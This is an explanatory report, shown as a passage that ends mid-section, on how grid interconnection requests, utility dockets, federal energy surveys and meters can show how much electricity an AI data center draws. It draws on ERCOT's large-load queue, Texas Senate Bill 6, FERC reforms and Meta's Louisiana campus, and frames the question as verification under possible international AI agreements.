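# Grid records, utility filings and treaty-installed meters as evidence of how much power an AI facility uses

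## What electricity use can show, and where it is measured

A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers. Those built for artificial intelligence (AI) contain much the same equipment as others, but a far larger share of it is graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Analysts usually call a site "hyperscale" only if it exceeds 100 megawatts (MW), enough to power about 80,000 American homes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). *Large Loads*, a study for the power industry by Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), puts the data centers and other large plants behind the current growth in electricity demand at 500 to 1,500 MW each. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), estimates that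 US data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) in 2024, 4.7% of the country's electricity.

A large AI facility's electricity use is hard to hide from the companies that supply it. Before the site can run, its owner normally has to ask a utility for a connection, the utility has to check that its lines can carry the load, and someone has to install meters for billing. Each step produces a record that could be evidence of how much power the facility uses.

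A rival government might want that evidence to judge how fast another country is building, and would want it more under an agreement to limit AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a party may see a strategic benefit in breaking such an agreement, so each side needs a way to check the other that does not depend on goodwill. They would mostly track AI chips through the supply chain, partly because secret data centers may be hard to detect and partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. On that view, electricity records supplement other checks.

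### From the transmission line to the chip

Transmission lines run at high voltage because the power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, and a higher voltage moves the same power with less current. A large data center usually sits near a line of 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts (kV). The site's electrical system joins the utility's at the point of interconnection. Transformers at a nearby substation lower the voltage to between 11 and 33 kV for distribution around the campus. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes the path from there. The power passes through switchgear, which is a set of metal cabinets containing circuit breakers, switches and meters, and then reaches smaller transformers beside the computer halls. These lower the voltage to 415 volts in a typical US design.

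The backup equipment connects at this stage. Each of the smaller transformers has a diesel generator next to it, and an automatic switch moves the load to the generator if the grid supply fails. A generator takes about a minute to start, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that responds within about ten milliseconds, powers the computers in the meantime. Layouts vary, and Meier and colleagues show a Google design with the generators on the medium-voltage network. They also note that a site devoted to AI training can do without a UPS if it saves its progress regularly.

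Inside the building, the path divides into two branches. One runs through the UPS and power distribution units, which split the supply among racks of servers, and ends at the chips. The other feeds chillers, pumps and fans. There are meters at several places along the path, and their readings belong to different people.

| Place | What a meter there records | Who normally holds the reading |
|---|---|---|
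| Point of interconnection or substation | Everything the site takes from the grid through that connection | The utility, which bills from it, and often the grid operator |
| Switchgear | Power to a building or hall, with or without its cooling | The facility's operator |
| UPS and power distribution units | Power to groups of racks, close to the IT load | The facility's operator |
| Server | Power to one machine | Whoever runs the servers, who may be a tenant |

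Only the figure at the top of the table is held by a company other than the operator or its tenant. The operator owns the equipment further in. The switchgear contains current and voltage transformers that scale the supply down to a level a meter can read. Power distribution units typically have a monitoring panel, as TestGuy's *Data Center Power Distribution Basics* describes, and an AI server has a small management controller that staff can query over a network even when the main processors are off. These inner readings are taken closer to the computing, but an outsider has to trust the operator to report them accurately.

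The outer meter misses any power the site generates for itself. It may also cover only one of several grid connections. NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, defines a large load as a facility or group of facilities at a single site behind "one or more" points of interconnection. The site's total draw from the grid is the sum of readings taken at all of its connections at the same moment. Timing also matters when adding up the use of different customers. The *February TAC Report* (2026) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, distinguishes the sum of each large customer's own monthly maximum from the most that all of them drew at once, which was 3,846 MW in February 2025. The first total can never be smaller than the second, and it is larger when customers peak at different times.

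### Power, energy and the ratios between them

Power is the rate of use at a moment, in megawatts. Energy is power summed over time, in megawatt-hours (MWh):

energy = average power × hours

A grid operator cares about power because its lines must carry the highest demand, while a bill depends largely on energy. Neither figure gives the other. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, showed ERCOT's board two demand curves with the same peak of 69,725 MW. One added up to 1,233,836 MWh and the other to 1,534,895 MWh, about a quarter more. The missing link is the load factor:

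load factor = average power ÷ peak power

If each curve covers 24 hours, their load factors are about 74% and 92%.

The IT load is the power that servers, storage and network equipment use. Cooling and electrical losses come on top, and engineers express them through power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total facility energy ÷ energy used by the IT equipment

A PUE of 1.2 means that the site uses a fifth more energy than its computers do. Meier and colleagues cite averages of about 1.56 for the industry and 1.09 for Google's own sites. Smith and colleagues model a PUE of 1.145 for American facilities serving AI equipment in 2024. These figures are annual averages. The overhead can be higher at full load, and the research group Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE" of 1.4 to estimate the most power a new AI data center will demand.

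IT power utilization is easy to confuse with load factor. *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency* (Rahkonen, 2026) defines it as the average power of the IT equipment over a year divided by its potential maximum, whereas load factor uses the peak that the site actually reached. A half-empty data center running steadily therefore has a high load factor but low IT power utilization.

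### A site with 100,000 chips

The H100 is a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, and its power needs are well documented. NVIDIA specifies a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for a server containing eight of them, or 1.275 kW per chip. A site with 100,000 chips would have 12,500 such servers:

12,500 × 10.2 kW = 127.5 MW

With an assumed PUE of 1.2, the whole site draws

127.5 MW × 1.2 = 153 MW

and if its average over the year is 80% of that maximum, it uses

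153 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.07 million MWh, or 1.07 TWh.

The site's power use therefore depends on where along the electrical path it is measured, and a figure in megawatts means little without that location. The GPUs alone, at 700 watts each, account for 70 MW. The rest of the server hardware brings this to about 130 MW, and a meter at the point of interconnection would record 153 MW.

The estimate above leaves out the storage machines and network switches that a real cluster needs. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, start from the same 1.275 kW per chip, add about 10% for this other equipment, and round up to an IT load of about 150 MW. Their figure for annual energy is 1.59 TWh, about 50% higher than the estimate above. Most of the gap comes from the loading. With an overhead of about 20%, 150 MW of computers would use 1.59 TWh if they ran at full power all year,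 but about 1.27 TWh at 80% loading.

The choice of PUE matters about as much. With 127.5 MW of servers, the site would draw 139 MW at Google's PUE of 1.09 and 199 MW at the industry average of 1.56. Epoch AI's peak PUE gives 179 MW, so 153 MW is probably low for the site's peak hour.

Measurements give the 80% figure some support. The Congressional Research Service cites an experiment in which a system with eight advanced GPUs drew a median of 7.92 kW during eight hours of AI training, which is 78% of NVIDIA's maximum for its own eight-GPU server. The experiment covered only one machine, though, and a large cluster also loses time to failures and restarts.

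Newer chips need more power each. NVIDIA's GB200 uses 1,200 watts per chip, compared with 700 for the H100, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A full rack of the GB200 family draws up to 130 kW. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. The trade publication Hashrate Index lists the new rack's power at about 190 kW in one operating mode and 230 kW in the other. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server manufacturer 2CRSi, gives the same range. That works out to 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU, including its share of the rack's other equipment. A hundred thousand of these GPUs would need 264 to 319 MW before any cooling outside the racks.

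### Five power figures for one site

News stories and official documents often give a data center's size as a single number of megawatts. It can be any of five, and the differences are large. For the 100,000-chip site they might look like this:

| Figure | What it describes | Example site |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The capacity in the owner's application to the utility | 245 to 307 MW |
| Contracted | The most the site may draw under its agreement | 200 MW (assumed) |
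| Installed | The capacity of the equipment on site, here the main transformers | 240 MVA, or about 228 MW |
| Peak | The highest power the site has drawn | 153 MW |
| Average | The year's energy divided by 8,760 hours | 122 MW |

Owners request more grid capacity than they expect to use. A request covers the computers, cooling and a design margin, and often later phases that may never be built. Vegas and colleagues found that the load of Texas data centers due to start between 2022 and 2024 was 49.8% of the amount requested. At that ratio, a site peaking at 153 MW would have requested 307 MW. Smith and colleagues also get about 50%, but they compare *average* power with interconnection capacity, which gives 245 MW for the same site. They add that the ratio is not well documented.

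A contract is firmer evidence than a request because it costs money. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) counts a load as contracted once all parties have signed an agreement and a financial commitment is in place. In a worked example, ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) counts a 100 MW data center with no signed contract as 27.6 MW. But a contract sets a ceiling on what the customer may draw, so it may be weak evidence of actual use.

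Installed capacity is also high, in this case because operators buy spares. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a campus with a peak of 150 MW that could run on two transformers of 80 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each, or add a third so that one can fail. With three, all share the load and each runs at about two-thirds of its rating. (A load's MVA figure is typically about 5% higher than its figure in megawatts of useful power.) Someone who counted the transformers from the air would overestimate the site's peak draw by about half. "Installed" can also refer to the IT load that the building was designed for. A slide version of Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* warns that no fixed factor converts this nameplate figure into either peak load or consumption.

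A meter shows a facility's peak and average power use, and the gap between them depends on the kind of computing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put typical power utilization at 50 to 60% for cloud computing and above 80% for AI training.

### Why a power reading does not show what the computers are doing

Smith and colleagues model the average power of an AI server as

average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

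Smith and colleagues assume that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power, that servers training a model are busy 80% of the time, and that servers answering users' queries will be busy 20% of the time by 2030, since operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. If a busy server is assumed, for simplicity, to draw its full rated power, training servers average 84% of their rating and query servers 36%. The 100,000-chip site would then average 129 MW when training and 55 MW when answering queries. A low reading could equally come from a site with half the chips. Smith and colleagues have little measured data to support the utilization rates, and some of the experts they consulted thought that idle power could reach half the rated level, which would narrow the gap between the two uses.

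How demand varies over time gives a further hint. Meier and colleagues describe the load of a training site as varying strongly and able to start or stop at a moment's notice. Query traffic varies moderately, and cryptocurrency mining is steady unless prices make it worth switching off. These differences could show up in second-by-second meter readings but not in a monthly bill. However, these are tendencies of operators with nothing to hide, and a state that knew it was being observed could run pointless calculations or use batteries to even out its demand. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's activity from power use against such an opponent, though easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Electricity use can support claims about scale with more confidence, because a site cannot have been running more equipment than the power it drew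 would feed.

### Five tests for a source of evidence

Grid applications, utility filings, transmission readings, traces of private power plants and treaty meters fail in different ways. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Does it show that a site exists? An application to connect can give away a project before construction starts, though many projects in the queue never go ahead. A meter at a declared facility is no help in finding an undeclared one.

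2. How much power does the site draw? The answer depends on which of the five figures the record contains, how large the error is, and whether it covers every connection and any on-site generation.

3. How soon does the information arrive? An application may come years ahead of the load, and its dates tend to slip: Vegas and colleagues found that new large loads in Texas started about 220 days late on average. A grid operator's live readings take seconds, and an annual survey describes a year that is already over.

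4. How independent is it of the operator? A utility's meter is better in this respect than a panel inside the data center. Where the state owns the utility and also stands behind the AI project, a foreign government would have reason to treat the two as one party.

5. Who may see it? The most accurate readings are often the least accessible, because utilities treat a customer's consumption as confidential. Even in its public totals, ERCOT merges any category with fewer than five customers so that nobody can work out an individual customer's data.

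## Requests to connect to the grid

The first electricity record of a new data center is usually its interconnection request, the owner's application to a utility for a new or larger supply. The request can appear before there is anything on the site to photograph, but it records only how much power the applicant wants.

Procedures vary across the United States. Texas is a useful example because it passed a law on large loads, Senate Bill 6, in 2025, and ERCOT publishes running totals of the requests it tracks.

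### From application to first power

The developer applies to the local utility that would own the connection, stating the full load it wants and when it wants it. The Texas Legislature's Senate Bill 6 covers customers of 75 MW or more, unless the state's Public Utility Commission decides a lower threshold is needed. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, these customers must show that they own, lease or have some other legal interest in the land, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and post financial security for each megawatt. They must also report backup generation, which slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) describe as on-site generation that could carry at least half of the site's demand. In a grid emergency, the grid operator ERCOT may tell such a site to run its generators or cut its load.

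Almost none of the information in these requests becomes public. ERCOT, the grid operator, publishes the queue only as aggregate megawatts, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that tabulates ERCOT's slides. The applications stay with the utility and ERCOT, so a foreign analyst can see only that the total has grown.

Engineers then study whether the network can carry the load. They need a dynamic model of the site, which describes mathematically how its demand behaves in the seconds after a fault on the grid. Until July 2026 ERCOT reviewed studies project by project. This method could miss conflicts between projects, because a line with 300 MW to spare can serve any one of three 300 MW projects but not all of them. Under its replacement, which ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) calls Batch Zero, ERCOT assesses the more advanced requests together.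 Planning rules that took effect in July (ERCOT, 2026) divide these requests into "base load", which needs no further study, and load that ERCOT will study and then allocate.

The allocation would be more useful to an outside analyst than the request, because it reflects what the grid can deliver as well as what the developer hopes for. ERCOT's chief executive told a state senate committee that each project will receive a figure in megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032, and that a document called the Load Commissioning Plan will make it formal (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). But these figures are shared privately, through the same channels as the application. ERCOT sent its first provisional classifications to the utilities in September (ERCOT, 2026, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*), and an April update described a planned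 web portal where customers could look up their own projects (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*).

The studies do lead to one public record, a list of the new lines and substations that the load requires. ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026) includes a "Medina County Large Load Additions Project" at $492 million and a similar project by CPS Energy, the utility that serves San Antonio, at $333.7 million. These entries show roughly where large customers will connect and which utility will serve them, but not who they are or how many megawatts they want. By contrast, the same document lists new power plants and batteries individually, with the capacity and planned start date of each. For example, it lists Rodeo Solar as 200 MW due on November 30, 2026.

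A project that wants to stay in Batch Zero must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for a 300 MW site. That is probably too little to deter a company about to spend billions of dollars on chips, but it makes a dozen speculative applications expensive. ERCOT also checks the paperwork of a sample of applicants. Vegas lists purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, real estate agreements, land use approvals, construction contracts and agreements with the site's future tenants. These documents would identify the tenant and show how far the project has advanced. Some of the land records may be public at a county office, but the purchase orders and tenant agreements are private.

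Contracts also come in stages. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* reports that the Texas commission voted in March 2026 to publish a draft rule implementing the new law. Mondaq describes the draft rule's first step as an "Intermediate Agreement", a preliminary contract between the developer and the utility. A full interconnection agreement follows and fixes the contracted capacity. Utilities file some large-load contracts and tariffs with regulators, so this is the first stage at which a facility's own terms might become public.

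ERCOT's operations staff must approve a site to energize before it can draw power. A site can get this approval long before it draws its full load, and ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) warns applicants that they may not get their full load on the date they requested. Political decisions can also change the date. In June, Billo (2026) told ERCOT's board in *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* that about 3.9 gigawatts (GW, or thousand megawatts) of large load should energize in the last quarter of the year. In August the governor ordered an audit, and ERCOT said that no large data center would get approval to come online until after the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

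### Why the totals are so large

ERCOT was tracking 63 GW of large-load requests at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026 the total was 474 GW, and Vegas attributes about 90% of it to data centers. That share would be about 427 GW, nearly 20 times the average power that Berkeley Lab estimates all American data centers used in 2024.

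Most of these requests are at an early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the breakdown for April 2026:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's later planning requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |
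| All requests through 2033 | 445.8 | 100% |

One cause is speculation, in which a developer asks for power before it has a tenant or financing, hoping that a place in the queue will attract both. ERCOT often has minimal information about such projects, according to Billo's presentation as reported in New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. In the July screening for Batch Zero, about 205 GW was eligible, while 315 projects totaling 274 GW had no qualifying study. Another 47 projects had studies but dropped out because nobody had submitted a dynamic model by the deadline. These figures give some idea of the scale, but the 274 GW doesn't measure how much is speculative, because some of the excluded projects may be serious and simply recent.

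Duplicate requests also add to the total. A company that needs one 300 MW site may apply in three places and build wherever it can get power first, which puts 900 MW into the queues. Senate Bill 6 requires a customer to tell its utility about any "substantially similar" request it is pursuing elsewhere in Texas if approval of that request would lead it to change, delay or withdraw its request to that utility.

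The rule covers only requests in Texas, so a duplicate in Ohio does not count. The customer may also withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details, so the utility could know that a duplicate exists without knowing which request it is. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* explains that the law tells the commission to prohibit utilities from selling, sharing or disclosing the information. The rule may well help a utility plan, but it does not help an outsider remove duplicates from ERCOT's total.

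Slow growth is the other large cause. The 445.8 GW counts every project at the size its owner wants by 2033. A campus that will add a building each year for five years is counted at its final capacity, even if the first building would use a fifth of that.

### The Texas audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to verify every data center advancing through the process before any project moved forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The audit covers 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with about 200 GW of future demand, according to ERCOT officials cited in ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

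Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* lists questions that go well beyond an ordinary application, covering projected annual and peak consumption, dependence on the ERCOT grid, on-site generation, and the ownership and control of each project. An analyst could use the annual and peak figures to calculate the load factor the developer expects, and from that guess what kind of computing it plans.

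These are still the developer's own projections. Projects that do not respond or do not pass verification lose their place in Batch Zero, which gives developers a strong reason to answer but only a moderate one to be accurate. State regulators conceded to a Texas House committee in August that they had no explicit authority over what Holland & Knight (2026) call "community impact" items and would rely on voluntary attestations for those. The commission and ERCOT have since recommended a law requiring data centers to register and supply accurate information about their electricity operations, according to *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (Office of the Texas Governor). Those registrations would be a much better record than the queue because they could cover sites that are already running.

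### PJM and the federal changes of 2026

PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, an area that includes the cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. It has no queue like ERCOT's, and local utilities and transmission owners handle the requests. In November 2025, PJM (2025) still considered it an open question whether grid operators should create queues for large loads. Anyone who wanted figures for requested, approved and energized load across PJM would have to collect them utility by utility. Utilities may count differently, and the same project may appear on more than one list.

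The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission but has little authority over ERCOT's grid, may change this. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators under its jurisdiction, including PJM, to justify or reform their rules for connecting large loads. The reform areas, summarized in FERC (2026), include transparency about transmission costs and a process for studying power plants that serve large loads nearby. Both could lead to better records of which upgrades and generators belong to which customers.

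PJM had meanwhile proposed its own plan to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. To run it, PJM would presumably have needed a central list of those customers and the generation each one brought. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, partly because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). For now, much of the record therefore remains with utilities and state regulators.

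The grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on November 16. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes PJM's proposal to study requests from large loads and generators together in one year-long review. If FERC accepts the proposal, PJM should have a study file on each large load, although a joint study would not in itself require PJM to publish the file. RMI, an energy research group, gives December 15 as the deadline for replies. The records are unlikely to become uniform soon, since New York's grid operator was planning to file its reforms around March 2027, according to the law firm Day Pitney.

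In an October filing, the Energy Department called for a way to follow each project over time and record whether it starts up, falls behind schedule, shrinks or is dropped, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The department wants this so that the cost of new power plants falls on the customers who caused it. Such a register would also be the most useful record of connection requests, because it would link each one to its outcome. Analysts could then calculate completion rates for each type of project instead of relying on a rough average from Texas.

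### How much approved load is running

Even the Texas average depends on how use is defined. In October 2025, ERCOT (2025) had approved 7,502 MW to energize and observed 4,126 MW in use, or 55%. The 4,126 MW is the sum of each customer's highest use that month. In April 2026, the share was 65% (5.9 GW of 9.1 GW). For March, however, LLI Radar shows only 43% (3,883 MW of 9,042 MW).

Use probably did not jump by half in a month. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines "observed energized" load by each customer's highest-ever demand, while the 3,883 MW is probably a monthly maximum like October's. A customer that once tested its site at full power and then cut back would count fully in the all-time figure but much less in the monthly one. None of these percentages is specific to AI, since ERCOT's large loads also include cryptocurrency mines and factories.

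### From a queue entry to a range

Suppose an analyst learns that a developer has asked for 300 MW in Texas, with supply to begin in January 2028. If there is no signed contract, ERCOT's planning practice of counting 27.6 MW for every 100 MW requested gives

300 MW × 0.276 ≈ 83 MW.

The 83 MW figure is an average over projects that go ahead and projects that do not. It is reasonable for adding up a long list of requests but misleading for a single site, which will draw either nothing or, most likely, much more than that.

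If the site does go ahead, the earlier finding by Vegas and colleagues that Texas data centers drew 49.8% of what they had requested gives a low figure for its eventual peak, and the 65% from April 2026 gives a higher one:

300 MW × 0.498 ≈ 149 MW

300 MW × 0.65 = 195 MW

Batch Zero provides for yearly allocations from 2028 to 2032. Their sizes depend on the local grid, so this example assumes the site gets five equal steps of 60 MW, one each January. The average Texas delay of about 220 days would push each step from January into August, so in July the site would still be on the previous year's allocation.

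| July of | Allocation | Peak draw if on time | Peak draw if 220 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60 MW | 30 to 39 MW | 0 |
| 2030 | 180 MW | 90 to 117 MW | 60 to 78 MW |
| 2032 | 300 MW | 149 to 195 MW | 120 to 156 MW |

A fair estimate for the summer of 2030 would therefore be 60 to 117 MW, although the queue has listed the project at 300 MW throughout. For 2032, the range is 120 to 195 MW. If average power is 80% of the peak, as in the example of the 100,000-chip site, the 2032 average would be 96 to 156 MW.

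The low end is probably too low. Both percentages come from groups that included late and half-finished sites, so also adjusting for a ramp and a delay counts some of the same shortfall twice. The high end may also be too low for an AI training site, since training runs closer to full capacity than cloud computing does. An analyst who must not underestimate the site's power use would keep 300 MW as the upper limit.

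### What a request proves

A request to connect is evidence that someone intends to build, and it becomes stronger evidence once there is a deposit, an equipment order and a signed agreement. It also gives a likely upper limit on the power the site will draw through that connection, because the utility has no reason to build for more than the customer requested and may be able to offer less. The limit does not cover a second connection, a later expansion or power plants on the site.

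A request is poor evidence of who will use the computers. Texas had to ask each project in its audit who owned and controlled it, which suggests that the applications had not made this clear. A request is also no evidence that the site is running. An analyst would need at least the approval to energize, and preferably a meter reading, to show that.

The lack of a request proves little. A developer could stay outside Senate Bill 6 by spreading its computers over several 70 MW sites, and a facility that runs entirely on its own generators doesn't need to request a connection. A foreign government cannot search files that utilities keep private, so it often couldn't tell a missing request from a confidential one.

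These files would be more useful if an agreement gave inspectors access to them, particularly for declared facilities. The operator wrote its application to the utility years earlier, when it had a commercial reason to ask for enough power. If it asked for 300 MW then and declares a 100 MW facility now, inspectors would have good grounds to ask about the other 200 MW, though a cancelled phase or a generous design margin might explain the difference.

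## Utility filings and government energy surveys in the United States

A developer's application for power usually stays in the utility's files, but the utility must disclose some information about a large new customer. In most states, a public commission sets the prices that privately owned utilities charge and approves their larger investments. A utility that wants to build a power plant for a data center, or give the data center's owner a special price, must justify the request in a docket, the commission's numbered file of applications, testimony and orders. Federal agencies separately collect annual figures on how much electricity each utility sold.

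State dockets often identify a particular site, but their figures are mostly for planned power. The federal reports give the electricity that customers actually used, combined across many customers. An analyst usually needs both to estimate what one facility draws.

### What utilities have to file

In a rate case, a utility asks the commission to change its prices. It files the sales and peak demand of each customer class because the commission has to divide the utility's costs among the classes. An AI campus is normally grouped with other large customers, so the filing doesn't show its individual use unless the class is very small. Several years can pass between rate cases.

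A special contract covers a single customer, identified by its own name or a subsidiary's. It typically sets the contracted capacity, price, duration and minimum payment. Utilities often ask the commission to keep the price and capacity confidential.

Large-load tariffs replace these individual deals with standard terms for every customer above a certain size. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes them as one of several emerging measures against speculative projects. Under a tariff that Ohio's commission approved in 2025, new data centers above 25 MW that connect to the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, whether they use it or not. Contracted capacity is therefore a better forecast of use than it used to be, since overstating it now costs money every month. But a customer's payments become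 a poor guide to its actual use, because a site that contracted for 200 MW and draws 80 MW would pay for grid capacity as if it drew 170 MW.

To build a large power plant or transmission line, a utility generally needs a certificate from the commission and must show that the project is necessary. Its application therefore describes the new load and maps the route of the line, which may end at the customer's fence. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) cites an expert who said that local grid projects are fairly easy to trace to a specific data center. Regional upgrades are harder to assign to anyone.

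Larger utilities under FERC's jurisdiction file Form 1, an annual financial report, but city-owned utilities and most cooperatives do not. For each rate schedule, the utility reports the energy sold, the number of customers and the average use per customer. If a schedule has only one customer, the average is that customer's consumption. An entry of 1.07 million MWh for one customer would mean an average draw of 122 MW, the same as the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example. The form also lists the utility's substations and their transformer capacity, but FERC instructs utilities to leave out any substation that serves only one industrial customer, so a substation built for a single AI campus could well be missing.

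Form EIA-861 has wider coverage, since it goes to utilities of every kind and to competing retail suppliers. It is one of ten electric power surveys run by the Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2025), the statistical agency within the Department of Energy. Companies report their sales, revenue and customer numbers in each state, divided into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation use. Most data centers fall under "commercial", along with shops and offices. In states where customers can choose their supplier, such as Texas and Ohio, the supplier reports the sale and the local utility reports only the delivery, so an analyst who looked only at the utility's sales would miss a data center that buys from a competing supplier.

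| Record | Does it identify a site? | Planned or actual use? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate case | Rarely | Both, by customer class |
| Special contract | Usually, sometimes under a subsidiary's name | Planned, and often redacted |
| Large-load tariff | No | Neither, only size thresholds and payment terms |
| Application to build a plant or line | Usually by location | Planned |
| FERC Form 1 | Only if a rate schedule has one customer | Actual energy for the year |
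| Form EIA-861 | No | Actual energy for the year |

### Meta's campus in Louisiana

In October 2024, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas-fired power plants and new transmission equipment (Docket U-37425). It described the customer only as a significant project in the north of the state. Meta announced in December that it would build a data center in Richland Parish. Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary, signed the electricity contract, and someone searching the docket for Meta would not recognize the name. The commission approved the plan in August 2025 by four votes to one.

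Entergy filed confidential material in two versions. In the public version, the sensitive figures are blacked out. The commission's staff can read the full version, as can parties to the case who sign a confidentiality agreement. A consumer group may therefore know the campus's planned load but be barred from making it public.

| Figure | Status | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,262 MW | Public in the docket | Combined capacity of the three gas plants |
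| Contracted load and yearly ramp | Redacted | The power Meta's subsidiary may draw, and when |
| More than 2,000 MW | Public statement by Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta's plan for the site |
| Up to 5,000 MW | Public statement by Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Meta's plan after several years of expansion |
| Metered use | Not part of the application | What the site draws once it is running |

The redaction hides less than it might seem to. Utilities need more generating capacity than their customers' peak demand, because plants break down and need maintenance. If Entergy sized the three plants to cover the campus with a reserve of 10 to 15%, the planned load would be

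2,262 MW ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1,967 MW to 2,262 MW ÷ 1.10 ≈ 2,056 MW.

That agrees with Zuckerberg's first figure. The reserve is an assumption, though, and Entergy could supply part of the load from its existing plants or use some of the new capacity for other customers. The calculation gives a plausible size for the first stage of the project. It doesn't show whether Meta will fill the buildings on time, and it doesn't cover later stages that need more power plants and separate approvals.

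The annual federal reports could help with that once the campus is running. A site that peaks at 2,000 MW and averages 80% of its peak would use

2,000 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 14 TWh a year.

Entergy Louisiana's retail sales before the project were about 55 TWh, so the campus would add about a quarter to them. An analyst could compare the utility's sales before and after the opening and attribute the difference to Meta. If weather and other customers' growth made the rest of the utility's sales uncertain by 2%, or 1.1 TWh, the error would be about 126 MW of average power, or 8% for a campus averaging 1,600 MW. For the 100,000-chip site, which averages 122 MW, the error would be about as large as the site's own demand. The method is therefore useful mainly for very large campuses served by medium-sized utilities.

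### Code names and records requests

Other states make more information public. Local officials near Tucson, Arizona, knew a planned data center campus as Project Blue. Tucson Electric Power's request to state regulators disclosed that the contracted capacity of the first stage was about 286 MW. The user was kept secret, unlike in Louisiana, where the company was public but the megawatts were not. In 2025, Arizona Luminaria, a local news site, obtained a county memo that named the user as Amazon Web Services.

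Developers use code names and non-disclosure agreements while negotiating for land, tax breaks and power. An official who signs an agreement promises not to reveal the company's identity or plans. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, because a landowner who knows that the buyer is Amazon will ask for more money and a rival may want the same site. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found non-disclosure agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers.

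A non-disclosure agreement does not override a public-records law, but most of these laws exempt trade secrets, and a requester may have to go to court over that exemption. In 2021, The Oregonian asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centers there used. The city treated the figure as Google's trade secret and sued to avoid releasing it. After about 13 months, the city gave up and released records showing that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. A newspaper with lawyers can win a case like this, but it gets the records a year or more late.

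Electricity records are harder to get than water records. Public records laws generally do not cover privately owned utilities because they are not public bodies, and states often exempt individual customers' bills from the laws that cover city-owned utilities. Federal agencies can withhold confidential commercial information under an exemption that the Supreme Court widened in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Before then, a company usually had to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Now it is largely enough that the company customarily and actually keeps the information private.

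Foreign analysts have no right to request public records in Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers. The state limits that right to its own citizens and some news media, and the Supreme Court upheld this restriction in *McBurney v. Young* in 2013. A foreign government could still read the public dockets online or rely on what American journalists find.

### The cryptocurrency survey that EIA withdrew

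Governments can avoid much of this inference by surveying operators directly. In January 2024, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried this with cryptocurrency miners, whose sites, like AI data centers, are large, electrically dense and quick to build. It planned to require 82 companies to report their electricity use each month.

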